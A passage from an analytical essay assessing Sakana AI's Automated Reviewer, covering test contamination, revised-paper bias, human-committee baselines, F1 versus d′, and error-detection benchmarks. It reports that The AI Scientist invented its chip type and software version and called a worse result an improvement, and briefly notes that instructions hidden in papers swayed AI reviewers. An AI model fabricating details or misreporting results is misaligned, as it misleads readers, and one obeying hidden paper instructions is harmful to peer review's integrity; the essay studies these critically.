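The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to training data. Research topics and writing styles change from year to year, and the accept share rose from 35% to 44%. A higher accept share doesn't affect balanced accuracy by itself, but it may be a sign that the rejected papers were different. If more weak papers were withdrawn in 2025, the papers ICLR rejected would have been better on average and harder to distinguish from accepted ones, which would raise the false positive rate without any contamination. Something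 else may also have made the 2025 papers easier to judge and hidden a larger effect of contamination.

A more direct test is to ask a model what it remembers. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose training data run to December 2025, well after ICLR published its 2025 decisions. GPT-5.5 recognised many of the papers, but its recall of the decisions was no better than chance after correcting for its tendency to answer "accept". It was also no more accurate on the papers it recognised than on the others.

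If a newer model from the same company couldn't recall decisions that were public before its training cutoff, memorization probably contributed little to o4-mini's results on older papers. This evidence is indirect because Lu and colleagues report no such test of o4-mini itself.

### Revised papers against unrevised ones

The validation used the final, "camera-ready" copies of accepted papers but the original submissions of rejected ones. Authors prepare the camera-ready copy after ICLR accepts a paper, and they can correct mistakes, explain unclear passages and add experiments that the reviewers requested. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that this difference could slightly bias the Automated Reviewer against papers that feedback could have improved.

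I think the larger problem is that using the revised versions of accepted papers makes the test easier. Suppose the human reviewers complained that a submission lacked a comparison with an established method, and the authors added one before publication. The committee had to judge the paper without the comparison, but the Automated Reviewer is given the version that includes it. Rejected papers still have the weaknesses their reviewers complained about. The difference in quality between accepted and rejected papers is therefore larger for the Automated Reviewer than it was for the committee.

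A camera-ready copy can also reveal the decision directly. It names the authors, who are anonymous in a submission, and often acknowledges funders or links to code. ICLR's template prints a line at the top of the page saying that the paper was published at the conference or, for a submission, that it is under review. The Automated Reviewer reads the raw text of the PDF, and Lu and colleagues don't mention removing any of this in their description of the validation.

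The reviewer can't have relied heavily on such clues, or it would have scored far higher than 69%. It accepted 45% of the rejected papers, none of which had been through final publication. But even a modest advantage would matter, because the builders' claim of human-level performance rests on a 3-point lead on the older papers and a tie on those from 2025. The 2025 papers don't rule out such an advantage, since the builders' acknowledgement covers the ICLR papers in general.

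Konan and colleagues left out ICLR 2024 because they could get its accepted papers only as camera-ready copies. For other years, they used the last anonymous version from the discussion period and removed page headers, author details and acknowledgements. Those versions can still contain changes that authors made in response to reviews.

The original submissions are hard to recover. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), ICLR doesn't preserve the PDFs that reviewers first saw, and existing datasets, including González-Márquez and Kobak's, don't consistently provide them. That study instead downloaded ICLR 2026 submissions after the decisions became public but before revised versions appeared. It used 50 of them, enough to study the text of reviews but too few to measure error rates well. Saving about 1,000 papers in the same way would allow a fair repeat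 of Lu and colleagues' test.

### How much agreement is possible?

No reviewer could predict every decision, because committees sometimes reach different conclusions about the same paper. Konan and colleagues estimated the limit from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. They assumed that each paper has its own probability of acceptance, then worked out how widely those probabilities must vary for two committees to disagree on 23% of papers. A judge who knew every paper's probability would be right about 80% of the time on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

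This is a rough estimate from one experiment at a different conference, and Konan and colleagues don't treat it as a hard limit. If it is about right, the Automated Reviewer achieves between half and two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

Newer systems have not done much better. Konan and colleagues trained models specifically to predict acceptance, and their best one reached 68% on ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026. The best general-purpose model in their comparison, which included GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached about 65%. The much older and weaker o4-mini scored 66% on its 2025 papers. The camera-ready copies may have helped o4-mini, but the prompts and papers also differed between the two tests.

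Their best model read images of the pages and beat the versions that read only text, so figures and layout seem to carry some information about a conference's decision that the Automated Reviewer can't use. Lu and colleagues found no gain from figures in their own design tests, but those tests were small and used a model without special training.

Agreement also varied greatly with the quality of the paper. Konan and colleagues' own models did well on the papers that human reviewers rated highest and lowest, while the general-purpose models were reliable only on the lowest-rated papers. On papers with middling ratings, every system performed close to chance. Lu and colleagues don't break down their results by rating, but if o4-mini follows the same pattern, its 69% combines good performance on obviously weak papers with near-chance performance on borderline ones, where a second opinion would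 be most useful.

The full ICLR dataset gives another reason to doubt the 2024 preprint's comparison of scores. Using 244,226 pairs of reviews, González-Márquez and Kobak found a correlation of 0.40 between two reviewers' scores for the same paper, compared with 0.14 in the preprint. Some of that agreement comes from reviewers changing their scores after discussion. But if 0.40 is closer to the truth, one human reviewer's score should have a correlation of about 0.52 with the average of three others' scores, compared with 0.18 for the 2024 automated reviewer.

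An independent test of the 2024 reviewer was even less favourable. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested it on ten human-written papers from OpenReview, five of which had been accepted and five rejected. The automated reviewer rejected nine and accepted one, which the human reviewers had rejected. Ten papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result fits the developers' own finding that this version was strict. The test is weak evidence about the current reviewer, which errs on the lenient side.

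### Other ways to test a reviewer

Past conference decisions are convenient for testing an automated reviewer because there are thousands of them, but each one reduces a paper's originality, importance, clarity and correctness to a single yes or no. A program could predict these decisions fairly well by recognising fashionable topics and polished writing, without checking any results. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternatives, several of which test more specific abilities.

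The FLAWS benchmark tests whether a reviewer can find errors planted in papers. It contains 713 paper-error pairs, each made by editing a paper so that a claim no longer held. A reviewer passes if it points to the right passage. Because the errors are planted, the experimenters know exactly what is wrong, and a human check confirmed 57 of 58 sampled errors as valid. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones researchers make by accident.

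The SPOT benchmark instead uses 91 real errors that authors have acknowledged in 83 papers. These are more realistic, but nobody can be sure that the list is complete. Experts who examined the results found a genuine error in units that wasn't on it. The scoring counts any unlisted error as a false alarm, so finding one can lower a reviewer's score.

Judging whether reviews are useful requires a different kind of evidence. For RevUtil, people rated 1,430 review comments on qualities such as whether an author could act on them. The project's automatic scorer receives only the comment, so it can't check the criticism against the paper. A randomised experiment at ICLR sent AI feedback to human reviewers on 18,946 reviews and recorded whether they revised them. This is valuable evidence about reviewers' behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the feedback was correct.

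Zhang and colleagues argue that each test supports claims only about the property it measures. They also concluded that the 2024 reviewer's validation didn't establish human-level performance under the same conditions, partly because the human figures came from a different conference. The 2026 validation has the same limitation, although it uses more papers and includes a year after the knowledge cutoff. It is reasonable evidence that the Automated Reviewer can roughly predict ICLR's decisions. Lu and colleagues reported no test with planted or acknowledged errors, so the 69% doesn't measure how often the reviewer would notice that a paper's results are wrong.

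## What "as good as human reviewers" means

The claim that the Automated Reviewer matches people is based on its balanced accuracy. Measured against ICLR's decisions, the program scored 69%, or 66% on the 2025 papers, while one NeurIPS committee scored 66% measured against another committee's decisions. This supports the modest claim that the program separates accepted from rejected papers about as well as a second committee would. But the program makes different mistakes from a committee, and its F1 score is higher than the committee's largely because of its leniency and the mix of papers in the tests.

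### Two committees for the same papers

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers picked 10% of submissions at random and assigned each to two committees, each with its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The papers' authors learned of the experiment just before the first reviews came out, and the organisers asked them to answer each set of reviews independently. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that this rule let in 92 extra papers.

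The experiment covered 882 papers, but authors withdrew 118 after seeing the reviews. Lu and colleagues left those out, which seems fair because the ICLR test sets apparently contain no withdrawn papers either. They treated one committee's decisions on the remaining 764 papers as correct and scored the other committee's decisions against them.

| | First committee accepted | First committee rejected |
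|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepted | 99 | 96 |
| Second committee rejected | 107 | 462 |

All the human figures come from these four counts:

- Accuracy is (99 + 462) / 764 = 0.73.
- The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first accepted (0.481) and rejected 462 of the 558 that the first rejected (0.828). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.654.
- F1 is 2 × 99 / (2 × 99 + 107 + 96) = 0.49.

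Lu and colleagues report the balanced accuracy as 0.66. The difference probably arises because they discard papers at random, since their significance tests use 0.660 in one place and 0.663 in another for the same human data. Swapping the committees' roles also gives 0.660. These differences are tiny, but the gap between people and the program on the 2025 papers is tiny too.

The accuracy of 0.73 is no better than rejecting every paper would have achieved. Beygelzimer and colleagues offer a more useful comparison. Their committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, while two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. The human reviewers therefore disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance.

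An earlier run of the experiment gave almost the same result. *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2021) reports that, of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Those counts give an accuracy of 0.74, an F1 of 0.51 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.67. The 2014 sample is small, but the human baseline doesn't appear to be a fluke of one year.

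### What the parity claim assumes

In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues describe the program as "performing on par with human reviewers". Sakana AI went further when it announced the paper, suggesting that the program is "as reliable as human reviewers at providing review scores". To get from the two percentages to either statement, a reader has to accept that:

1. the NeurIPS figure measures how well human reviewers judge papers;
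2. the NeurIPS and ICLR tests were about equally hard;
3. agreeing with a committee's decision is a sign of good judgment;
4. any remaining difference between people and the program is too small to matter.

Each of these is partly true.

### A committee is not a reviewer

The NeurIPS figure is for whole committees. A single reviewer would presumably agree with another committee less often, because one person's opinion is noisier than a group's. In this respect, the program met a higher standard than the phrase "human reviewers" implies. But Lu and colleagues write in their supplement that the program's F1 score is higher than the average human reviewer's, although the experiment they cite gives no F1 score for individual reviewers.

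*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) measured individual reviewers, using 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. The average human reviewer matched the conference's decision 83.9% of the time. The paper's AI system, which merges reviews from one model prompted to play many kinds of reviewer, matched it 81.8% of the time. The Automated Reviewer's 66% on papers from the same conference looks poor next to the human figure.

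That comparison would be unfair to the program, though. The human reviewers in the sample helped make the decisions they were then graded against, whereas the second NeurIPS committee had no influence on the first. The sample was also easier than a normal one. Sahu and colleagues included all 593 of ICLR's orals and spotlights, but only 300 of its 3,115 other accepted papers. Orals and spotlights therefore made up two-thirds of the accepted papers in the sample, compared with 16% at the conference.

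The human baseline is either 66% or 84%, depending on whose decisions are scored and what they are scored against. The NeurIPS figure is the better baseline because its two sets of judges worked independently.

### Different papers, different information

The human committees and the program judged no papers in common. The human result comes from one year of NeurIPS, and the program's results come from nine years of ICLR. The program had the advantage of reading revised versions of accepted papers, while the committees could read the authors' replies.

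The NeurIPS experiment also has a flaw that may make human reviewers look slightly worse. Some authors put more work into answering the more favourable set of reviews, and for 50 papers they replied only on the copy with the higher average score. This could have made the two committees disagree more. Committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the other papers still under review, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that the authors' behaviour may explain the gap.

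The difference in acceptance rates between the conferences may matter less. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that if the committees had also accepted every paper marked as a near miss, their agreement would have been 35% better than chance, the same as for the real decisions. A much stricter conference would have been far less consistent. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers as orals or spotlights and agreed on only three.

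Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact". They call it "the only possible comparison" because ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions, and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment of its kind. That is a good reason to use it, and the 2014 data would have changed little, but the comparison is still inexact. A conference that repeated the experiment could settle the matter by giving the program the same duplicated submissions as the two committees.

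### A noisy answer key

Committees often disagree, so any judge graded against a single committee loses points by chance. The human score of 65% or 66% is still well below the limit of about 80% that Konan and colleagues estimated, so a reviewer can match a second committee without reaching the best possible score.

Some of the noise comes from papers that are not borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about papers on which the committees had split. In 45% of the answers, the respondent still agreed with their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. A program that agreed perfectly with a human committee would miss the same problems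 the committee missed.

The program and a second human committee can also get equal scores while making different kinds of error. Much of the committee's error comes from chance, such as which reviewers were assigned the paper, so adding a third committee and taking a majority vote would remove some of it. Running the program again would probably help much less, because its reviews all come from the same model and prompt.

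### Finding no difference is not proof of equality

Lu and colleagues ran two kinds of significance test. The first compared accuracy on sets with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, 412 for the human committees and 698 or 876 for the Automated Reviewer.

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024 papers | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.319 |
| 2025 papers | 0.663 | 0.660 | 0.921 |

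A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the automated and human reviewers were equally accurate. Values of 0.319 and 0.921 are not good evidence of a difference. They don't establish that there is none, because a test with a small sample can miss even a large difference.

An interval for the size of the difference is more informative. Lu and colleagues don't give one, but it can be calculated from their accuracies and sample sizes. On the older papers, the program could plausibly be from 3 percentage points worse than a human committee to 9 points better. On the 2025 papers, it could be from 6 points worse to 5 points better. If the program were 6 points worse, a test of this size would fail to detect the difference more than 40% of the time.

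Six points is a lot here, because the human committee beat guessing by only about 15 points. Using all the rejected papers instead of discarding many of them would narrow the 2025 interval to about 5 points either way.

Researchers who want to show equality usually run an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check that the confidence interval stays within that limit. The test conventionally uses a 90% interval, which is narrower than the 95% intervals above. Lu and colleagues didn't choose a limit. Their 2025 result would have barely passed with a limit of 5 points and failed with a limit of 3.

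These intervals account only for chance in which papers were sampled. They don't account for differences between the conferences or the effect of the revised papers, which could easily amount to several points.

### Why the program wins on F1

The second kind of test compared F1 scores. The program scored higher than the human committee by 0.128 on the older papers (95% interval 0.060 to 0.200) and by 0.172 on the 2025 papers (0.105 to 0.241), with P values below 0.001. Only these F1 results fit the *Nature* paper's description of its results as "statistically significant".

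The F1 scores are hard to compare because F1 tends to rise with the accept share, which was 27% for NeurIPS's first committee and 35% and 44% in the two ICLR sets. The table shows the F1 that each reviewer's error rates would produce at each accept share. Lu and colleagues published three of these figures: 0.49 for people, and 0.62 and 0.67 for the program. The others are calculated from the error rates, assuming those rates would stay the same at a different conference.

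| Accept share | Human committee | Automated Reviewer | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.49 | 0.54, or 0.51 with its 2025 error rates | 0.42 |
| 35% (ICLR 2017–2024) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 44% (ICLR 2025) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

If the share of accepted papers were the same as at NeurIPS, the program's lead over human reviewers would shrink from 0.13 to 0.05, or from 0.17 to 0.02 with its 2025 error rates. Neither smaller lead would be statistically significant.

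At ICLR's acceptance rates, the program's F1 score is still about 0.1 higher than the human score, but F1 measures skill poorly at those rates. Accepting every paper in the older set would score 0.52, above the published human figure of 0.49. In the 2025 set, accepting every paper would also score higher than a committee with the NeurIPS error rates.

In the builders' own tests, even very lenient AI reviewers beat the human F1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accepted nearly everything in the 2024 tests, had an F1 of 0.55 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, barely better than guessing. The version of o4-mini told to accept when unsure had an F1 of 0.54. The 2024 preprint called GPT-4o's F1 of 0.57 "superhuman".

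Lu and colleagues warn that differences between the two groups of papers could explain the program's higher F1. Much of that lead disappears when the acceptance rates are equal, so the warning should have appeared next to the claim in the main text.

### Opposite mistakes

The program missed fewer of the accepted papers than the second human committee did (17% versus 52%), but it let in more of the rejected ones (about half versus 17%).

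Suppose the second committee and the program both judged the same 100 NeurIPS papers, of which the first committee had accepted 27. The second committee would accept about 26, including 13 of the 27. With its error rates from the older ICLR papers, the program would accept about 55, including 22 of the 27. The program would accept many more of the first committee's choices, but these would make up only 40% of its acceptances, compared with 51% for the second committee. With the program's 2025 error rates, its share would fall to 37%.

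The supplement to the *Nature* paper lists the false positive rate among the measures on which the program is "comparable" to people, but the program's rate of 0.45 is more than twice the human rate of 0.17.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology and engineering, can separate a judge's strictness from the judge's ability to tell two groups apart. It treats each verdict as the result of comparing a noisy score with a cut-off. Moving the cut-off makes the judge stricter or more lenient without changing the scores. d′ ("d-prime") measures how far apart the two groups' average scores are, in standard deviations, and is zero for a judge who guesses.

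Applying the method to the published error rates gives a d′ of 0.90 for the human committee, 1.08 for the program on the older papers and 0.90 for the program on the 2025 papers. People and the program therefore seem about equally able to tell accepted papers from rejected ones, but the program has a lower threshold for acceptance. The calculation assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and it can't correct for the revised papers. The d′ values are still better evidence for parity than the F1 scores, because leniency alone can't raise d′.

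If the program differs from a committee mainly in having a lower threshold for accepting papers, the builders could raise that threshold so that the program resembles a committee in both its skill and its mistakes. Their stricter prompt came close to the human error rates in a small test.

### How closely do human scores agree?

Sakana AI's statement was about review scores, not decisions. Lu and colleagues made the only published comparison of scores, for the 2024 reviewer, and found a correlation of 0.18 between its scores and the human average.

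Later estimates of how closely two human reviewers agree vary widely, and most are higher than the 0.14 in the 2024 preprint:

| Source | Papers | Correlation between two human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (2024 preprint) | 500 from ICLR 2022 | 0.14 |
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 from ICLR 2026 | 0.14 |
| Baumann and colleagues | All ICLR reviews in their data | 0.18 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 submitted for ACL 2025 | 0.31 |
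| González-Márquez and Kobak | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.40 |

The third estimate from the bottom and the ACL figure both appear in *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), a study of papers submitted to ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. Human reviewers there agreed more about rejected papers (0.41) than about accepted ones (0.21), although only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review. People may find it easier to agree that a paper is bad than on how good it is.

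The NeurIPS experiment points to a similar level of agreement. Its full report, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), gives correlations of about 0.58 between the two committees' average scores. Averages agree more closely than individual scores, so if each committee had three or four reviewers per paper, the correlation between two individual reviewers would be about 0.26 to 0.32.

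With a correlation of 0.31 between individual human reviewers, one person's score should have a correlation of about 0.42 with the average of three others, well above the 2024 Automated Reviewer's 0.18.

Newer models may do better. The best model that Hatzel and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached 0.28 with its best prompt, close to the 0.31 for human reviewers. However, they compared the model with whichever human review came nearest to its score, which favors the model. Its scores were also further from the human average than if it had given every paper 2.5 out of 5, which can happen when a model ranks papers in roughly the right order but uses the scale very differently from people.

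Lu and colleagues published no such correlation for the o4-mini reviewer, so Sakana AI's statement about that reviewer's scores is based on a test of its decisions.

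## Whether it can tell if a paper is sound

There is little evidence that the Automated Reviewer can tell whether a paper's results are right, which is a different ability from predicting a conference's decision. The closest test comes from Sakana AI itself, in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that the 2024 design of the reviewer, apparently running on o4-mini or a similar model, gave scores that moderately matched human ones. But when given papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors, the reviewer found the error in only 9% to 14% of cases.

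Newer systems do much better. One from Google found 26 of 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers, but it uses a stronger model and far more computing, and it was built to look for errors.

### How a reviewer can agree without checking

A paper is sound if its claims follow from experiments that were correctly designed, run and reported. Conference committees also weigh other qualities, and they miss some errors.

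Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and accepts 50. Ten of the accepted papers and ten of the rejected ones contain an error that invalidates the main result, and the committee missed all of these errors. A program scores the papers on how fashionable their topics are, how clear their writing is and how many datasets they use, without checking any results.

| | Papers | Program accepts |
|---|---|---|
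| Conference accepted, sound | 40 | 32 |
| Conference accepted, flawed | 10 | 8 |
| Conference rejected, sound | 40 | 12 |
| Conference rejected, flawed | 10 | 3 |

The program accepts 80% of the papers that the conference accepted and rejects 70% of those it rejected, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. That is higher than the Automated Reviewer's 0.69 and the human committee's 0.66. But it accepts 55% of the sound papers (44 of 80) and 55% of the flawed ones (11 of 20), so its verdict is no help in telling whether a paper is sound.

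The example is extreme, because real committees catch some errors. If the committee had rejected 15 of the 20 flawed papers, and the program still accepted 80% of the papers the committee accepted and 30% of those it rejected, the program would accept about 43% of the flawed papers and 58% of the sound ones. Even this estimate probably overstates how well the program separates them, because a program that never checks for errors would be likely to accept more than 30% of the papers that the committee rejected only for a hidden error.

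*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to judging AI reviewers by their verdicts. Two reviews can make the same recommendation but identify entirely different problems, and one of them may be wrong about every problem it identifies.

### A flawed paper by The AI Scientist

"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", the paper on toy data whose review appeared earlier, is a useful test because The AI Scientist's makers examined the paper, the code and the logs. The AI Scientist wrote the paper in 2024 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

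The paper is about diffusion models, which generate data by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Here the data are points on a plane that form a circle, a line, a dinosaur or two crescents called "moons". The proposed model has two branches. The branch for overall shape receives a point's two coordinates, and the branch for fine detail receives an "upscaled" version of the point. The weights of the two branches change from step to step.

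The upscaling doesn't work as described. According to the paper, a layer turns the two coordinates into four numbers, and the detail branch processes all four. In the code that Lu and colleagues printed in 2024, the branch uses only the first two. Each of these is a weighted sum of the original coordinates plus a constant, so the branch gets the same information in a slightly different form. Using all four would have added no information either, because a layer of this kind can't create detail that isn't in its input. A reader needs the code to find the programming error, but can see from the paper's equations that the upscaling adds no information.

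Lu and colleagues concluded that the method improved the results but that the paper's explanation might be wrong. They suggested that the model resembles a mixture of experts, a common design in which several subnetworks share the computation. They also found that The AI Scientist had guessed the version of its software, in addition to inventing the chip type.

The paper measures success by KL divergence, which is lower when the generated points are distributed more like the real ones:

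| Dataset | Original model | Two branches, equal weights | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.345 |
| Dinosaur | 0.989 | 0.820 | 0.862 |
| Line | 0.161 | 0.172 | 0.153 |
| Moons | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.093 |

On the moons data, the final model did worse than the original. The paper reports this as a "3.3% improvement", and its conclusion claims reductions on all four datasets. Lu and colleagues found that the main figures matched the experiment logs, so the error is in the interpretation.

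The table has further problems that Lu and colleagues don't list. The paper credits the adaptive weights for its headline result, a 12.8% reduction on the dinosaur data, but fixed, equal weights gave a 17% reduction on the same data. The adaptive model scored 0.871 on the dinosaur in one run and 1.034 in another that the paper describes as an analysis of the weights. If both runs used the same model, chance variation between runs was larger than the headline improvement. The paper has no repeated runs or error margins to settle this.

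The final model is also much larger than the original, because each branch is about the size of the original network. The paper doesn't compare it with a single-branch network of equal size, so the extra capacity alone could explain the gains.

### What the review caught and missed

The 2024 reviewer wrote the published review of this paper, but the supplement to the 2026 paper reprints it word for word and attributes it to "the Automated Reviewer", so a reader could easily mistake it for the work of o4-mini. Lu and colleagues don't publish a review of this paper by the newer version, but they used that version to rescore the diffusion papers that The AI Scientist wrote with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The highest score fell from 6 to 4. If this paper was among them, the newer version gave it at most 4, compared with 5 in the published review.

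| Problem | Where a reader could find it | In the review? |
|---|---|---|
| Detail branch uses two of the four numbers | Code | No |
| Invented chip type | Records of the run | No |
| Worse result called an improvement | Text | No |
| Equal weights beat adaptive weights on the dinosaur | Results table | No |
| No comparison with a network of equal size | Text | No |
| No clear reason for the branches to specialise | Text and equations | Partly |
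| Much higher computing cost | Text | Yes |
| Only simple, two-dimensional data | Text | Yes |

The criticism that came closest to a real flaw was that the paper lacked a detailed theoretical justification for its two branches. The criticism about the amount of computation was correct, but the paper had already reported that training took about twice as long. The data was limited because of the template that the researchers supplied. The review also included a request for more ablation studies, but the example given was a comparison of different "aggregators", and the paper doesn't have any aggregators.

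The "autoencoder aggregator" that the review found unclear is a term from another field. *Hierarchically Structured Meta-learning* (2019) uses it for a component that summarises a whole training set, and proposes two types. The term therefore probably came from the example review in the prompt or from the model's training data.

Lu and colleagues were more positive about the review. They wrote that it raised valid concerns, and credited it with asking why performance varied between datasets and how the upscaling affected the detail branch. Neither question is in the review they printed, though they may have been thinking of another of the five reviews in the ensemble. They also conceded that the reviewer only partly captured the paper's true shortcomings, citing the upscaling question as their example of what it caught.

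They think finding those shortcomings takes some knowledge of the field. That is true of the upscaling layer, but anyone who knows that lower is better can see that going from 0.090 to 0.093 is not an improvement. The reviewer had the information it needed to catch this error, but it rated the paper's soundness 3 out of 4, or "good".

The decision to reject was probably right, since few leading conferences would accept this paper. In a test against conference decisions, the review would therefore count as a success, even though it missed most of the paper's serious problems.

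### Would logs and a literature search help?

Lu and colleagues argue that having the Automated Reviewer judge only the finished paper keeps its comparison with human reviewers fair, since humans typically do the same. They suggest giving later versions intermediate outputs, such as experiment logs, and the ability to search the literature and retrieve citations.

Logs and code would have exposed some of the problems in the dual-scale paper, including the error in the detail branch. They would also have exposed the overlap between training and test data in the paper that passed workshop review. But the mistaken claim about the moons data was in the text the reviewer already had, and giving it more documents wouldn't fix that kind of oversight.

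A literature search would help the reviewer judge originality. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that The AI Scientist can write a paper on an idea without noticing that others have already explored it. The dual-scale paper had only nine references. A search might also stop a reviewer from objecting that something doesn't exist when it appeared after the model's training data ended.

There is some evidence that access to code helps AI reviewers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, AI reviewers could open the files that authors had submitted, which included source code for 74% of the papers. Scientists who assessed the reviews praised this use of code in 28 comments. In one case, GPT-5.2 noticed that a physics paper's main equation and its algorithm described the central calculation differently, and that the code supported two versions of it, so a reader couldn't tell which one the authors had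 used. The scientist assessing that review said checking code took too long to do regularly.

So the limit Lu and colleagues set for fairness also removes one of the main advantages a program could have over a human reviewer.

### Planting errors in papers

Teo and colleagues built a benchmark to measure whether AI reviewers notice when a paper contradicts itself. Yutaro Yamada, a member of the team, also co-led the 2026 work on The AI Scientist. The team took 257 papers from five leading AI conferences and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro map each one as a network of claims, evidence and methods. They then rewrote passages to contradict the rest of the paper, and produced a separate PDF for each of the 1,164 contradictions.

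The map measures how serious each error is by its distance from the paper's main claims. An error that contradicts a main claim has distance 0, and one that affects a minor detail several steps away has a greater distance. OpenAI's o3 judged whether a review had identified the planted error. On unaltered papers, where the right answer was always no, o3 was correct 99.9% of the time. In a check, it recognised about 87% of the genuine detections, so the published rates may be slightly too low.

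Teo and colleagues compared three existing reviewers with their new one, which reads the paper in three passes before writing a review. One of the existing reviewers used the 2024 reviewer's design, but they don't appear to have run it on GPT-4o. Their cost comparison lists the prices OpenAI charged for o4-mini and the closely related o3-mini, which were $1.10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $4.40 per million output tokens.

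The new system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of the three older systems. The 2024 design therefore found at most about a fifth of them, even though an error counted as found if any one of four reviews mentioned it.

The planted errors were probably easier to find than natural ones. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, which could have made them stand out. Teo and colleagues therefore also used papers that authors had withdrawn from a public archive and commented on to explain what was wrong.

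| System | Found the stated error | Raised a similar problem | Correlation with human scores, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 16% | 26% | 0.59 |
| 2024 reviewer's design | 9% | 14% | 0.54 |
| AgentReview | 6% | 18% | 0.20 |
| LLM-Review | 2% | 5% | −0.01 |

The 2024 design matched human scores nearly as well as the new system on ICLR papers, and slightly better on papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference (0.44 against 0.43). Its average scores also clearly separated accepted from rejected papers, but it found far fewer errors. AgentReview, which simulates a committee of reviewers with different characters, barely matched human scores but raised a problem similar to the authors' own more often than the 2024 design did.

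These results are the most direct evidence that a reviewer of this kind can do well on agreement but poorly on error detection. The correlations aren't quite comparable with those in earlier sections, because GPT-4.1 estimated each system's score from the text of its reviews. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, which machine-learning reviewers weren't designed for, and some of the authors' comments were too vague to match. A reviewer might do better than 9% to 14% on machine-learning papers, but the older systems also missed most of the errors planted in AI papers.

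Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, and Teo and colleagues found that instructions hidden in a paper strongly influenced every system they tested.

### Are the criticisms correct?

An AI reviewer can also report problems that don't exist. To study this, Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, which took them 469 hours. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. Each paper's human reviews and pre-review manuscript were public.

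The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They worked as agents that could open files, run programs and search the web, although the researchers blocked the publishers' sites. A scientist in the relevant field judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, the scientist judged how significant it was, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

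| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human by a statistically significant margin, and the other two AI reviewers scored about the same as the best human.

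The format probably helped the AI reviewers. Their prompt limited them to five criticisms and required supporting quotations, while human reviewers had no such instructions and made about nine criticisms on average. A person who lists every small correction will have a lower share of significant points than a program that must choose five. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI reviewers, which seems right for how much they can cover but not for the average quality of their criticisms.

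The scientists' judgments were also imperfect. Two scientists assessing the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time. The differences in correctness between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewer, and between the three models, are small compared with that level of disagreement.

Many of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from careless reading. In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a model had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript included an equation and several lines of explanation for that correction. Even more often, the models didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 asked a particle physics collaboration to release internal data that such groups aren't expected to publish.

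This study measures whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct, but not how many of a paper's errors they found. Its closest substitute is a comparison between the AI and human reviews. One AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a given human made, close to the 26% that another human made. The three AI reviewers together made 46%. No human made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. An AI reviewer can therefore add valid points to a human panel, but a review that lists no serious problems is weak evidence that the paper has none.

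King and Worthington's comparison of AI and expert reviews points in the same direction as GPT-5.2's result, but neither study tested the Automated Reviewer.

### A tool built to find errors

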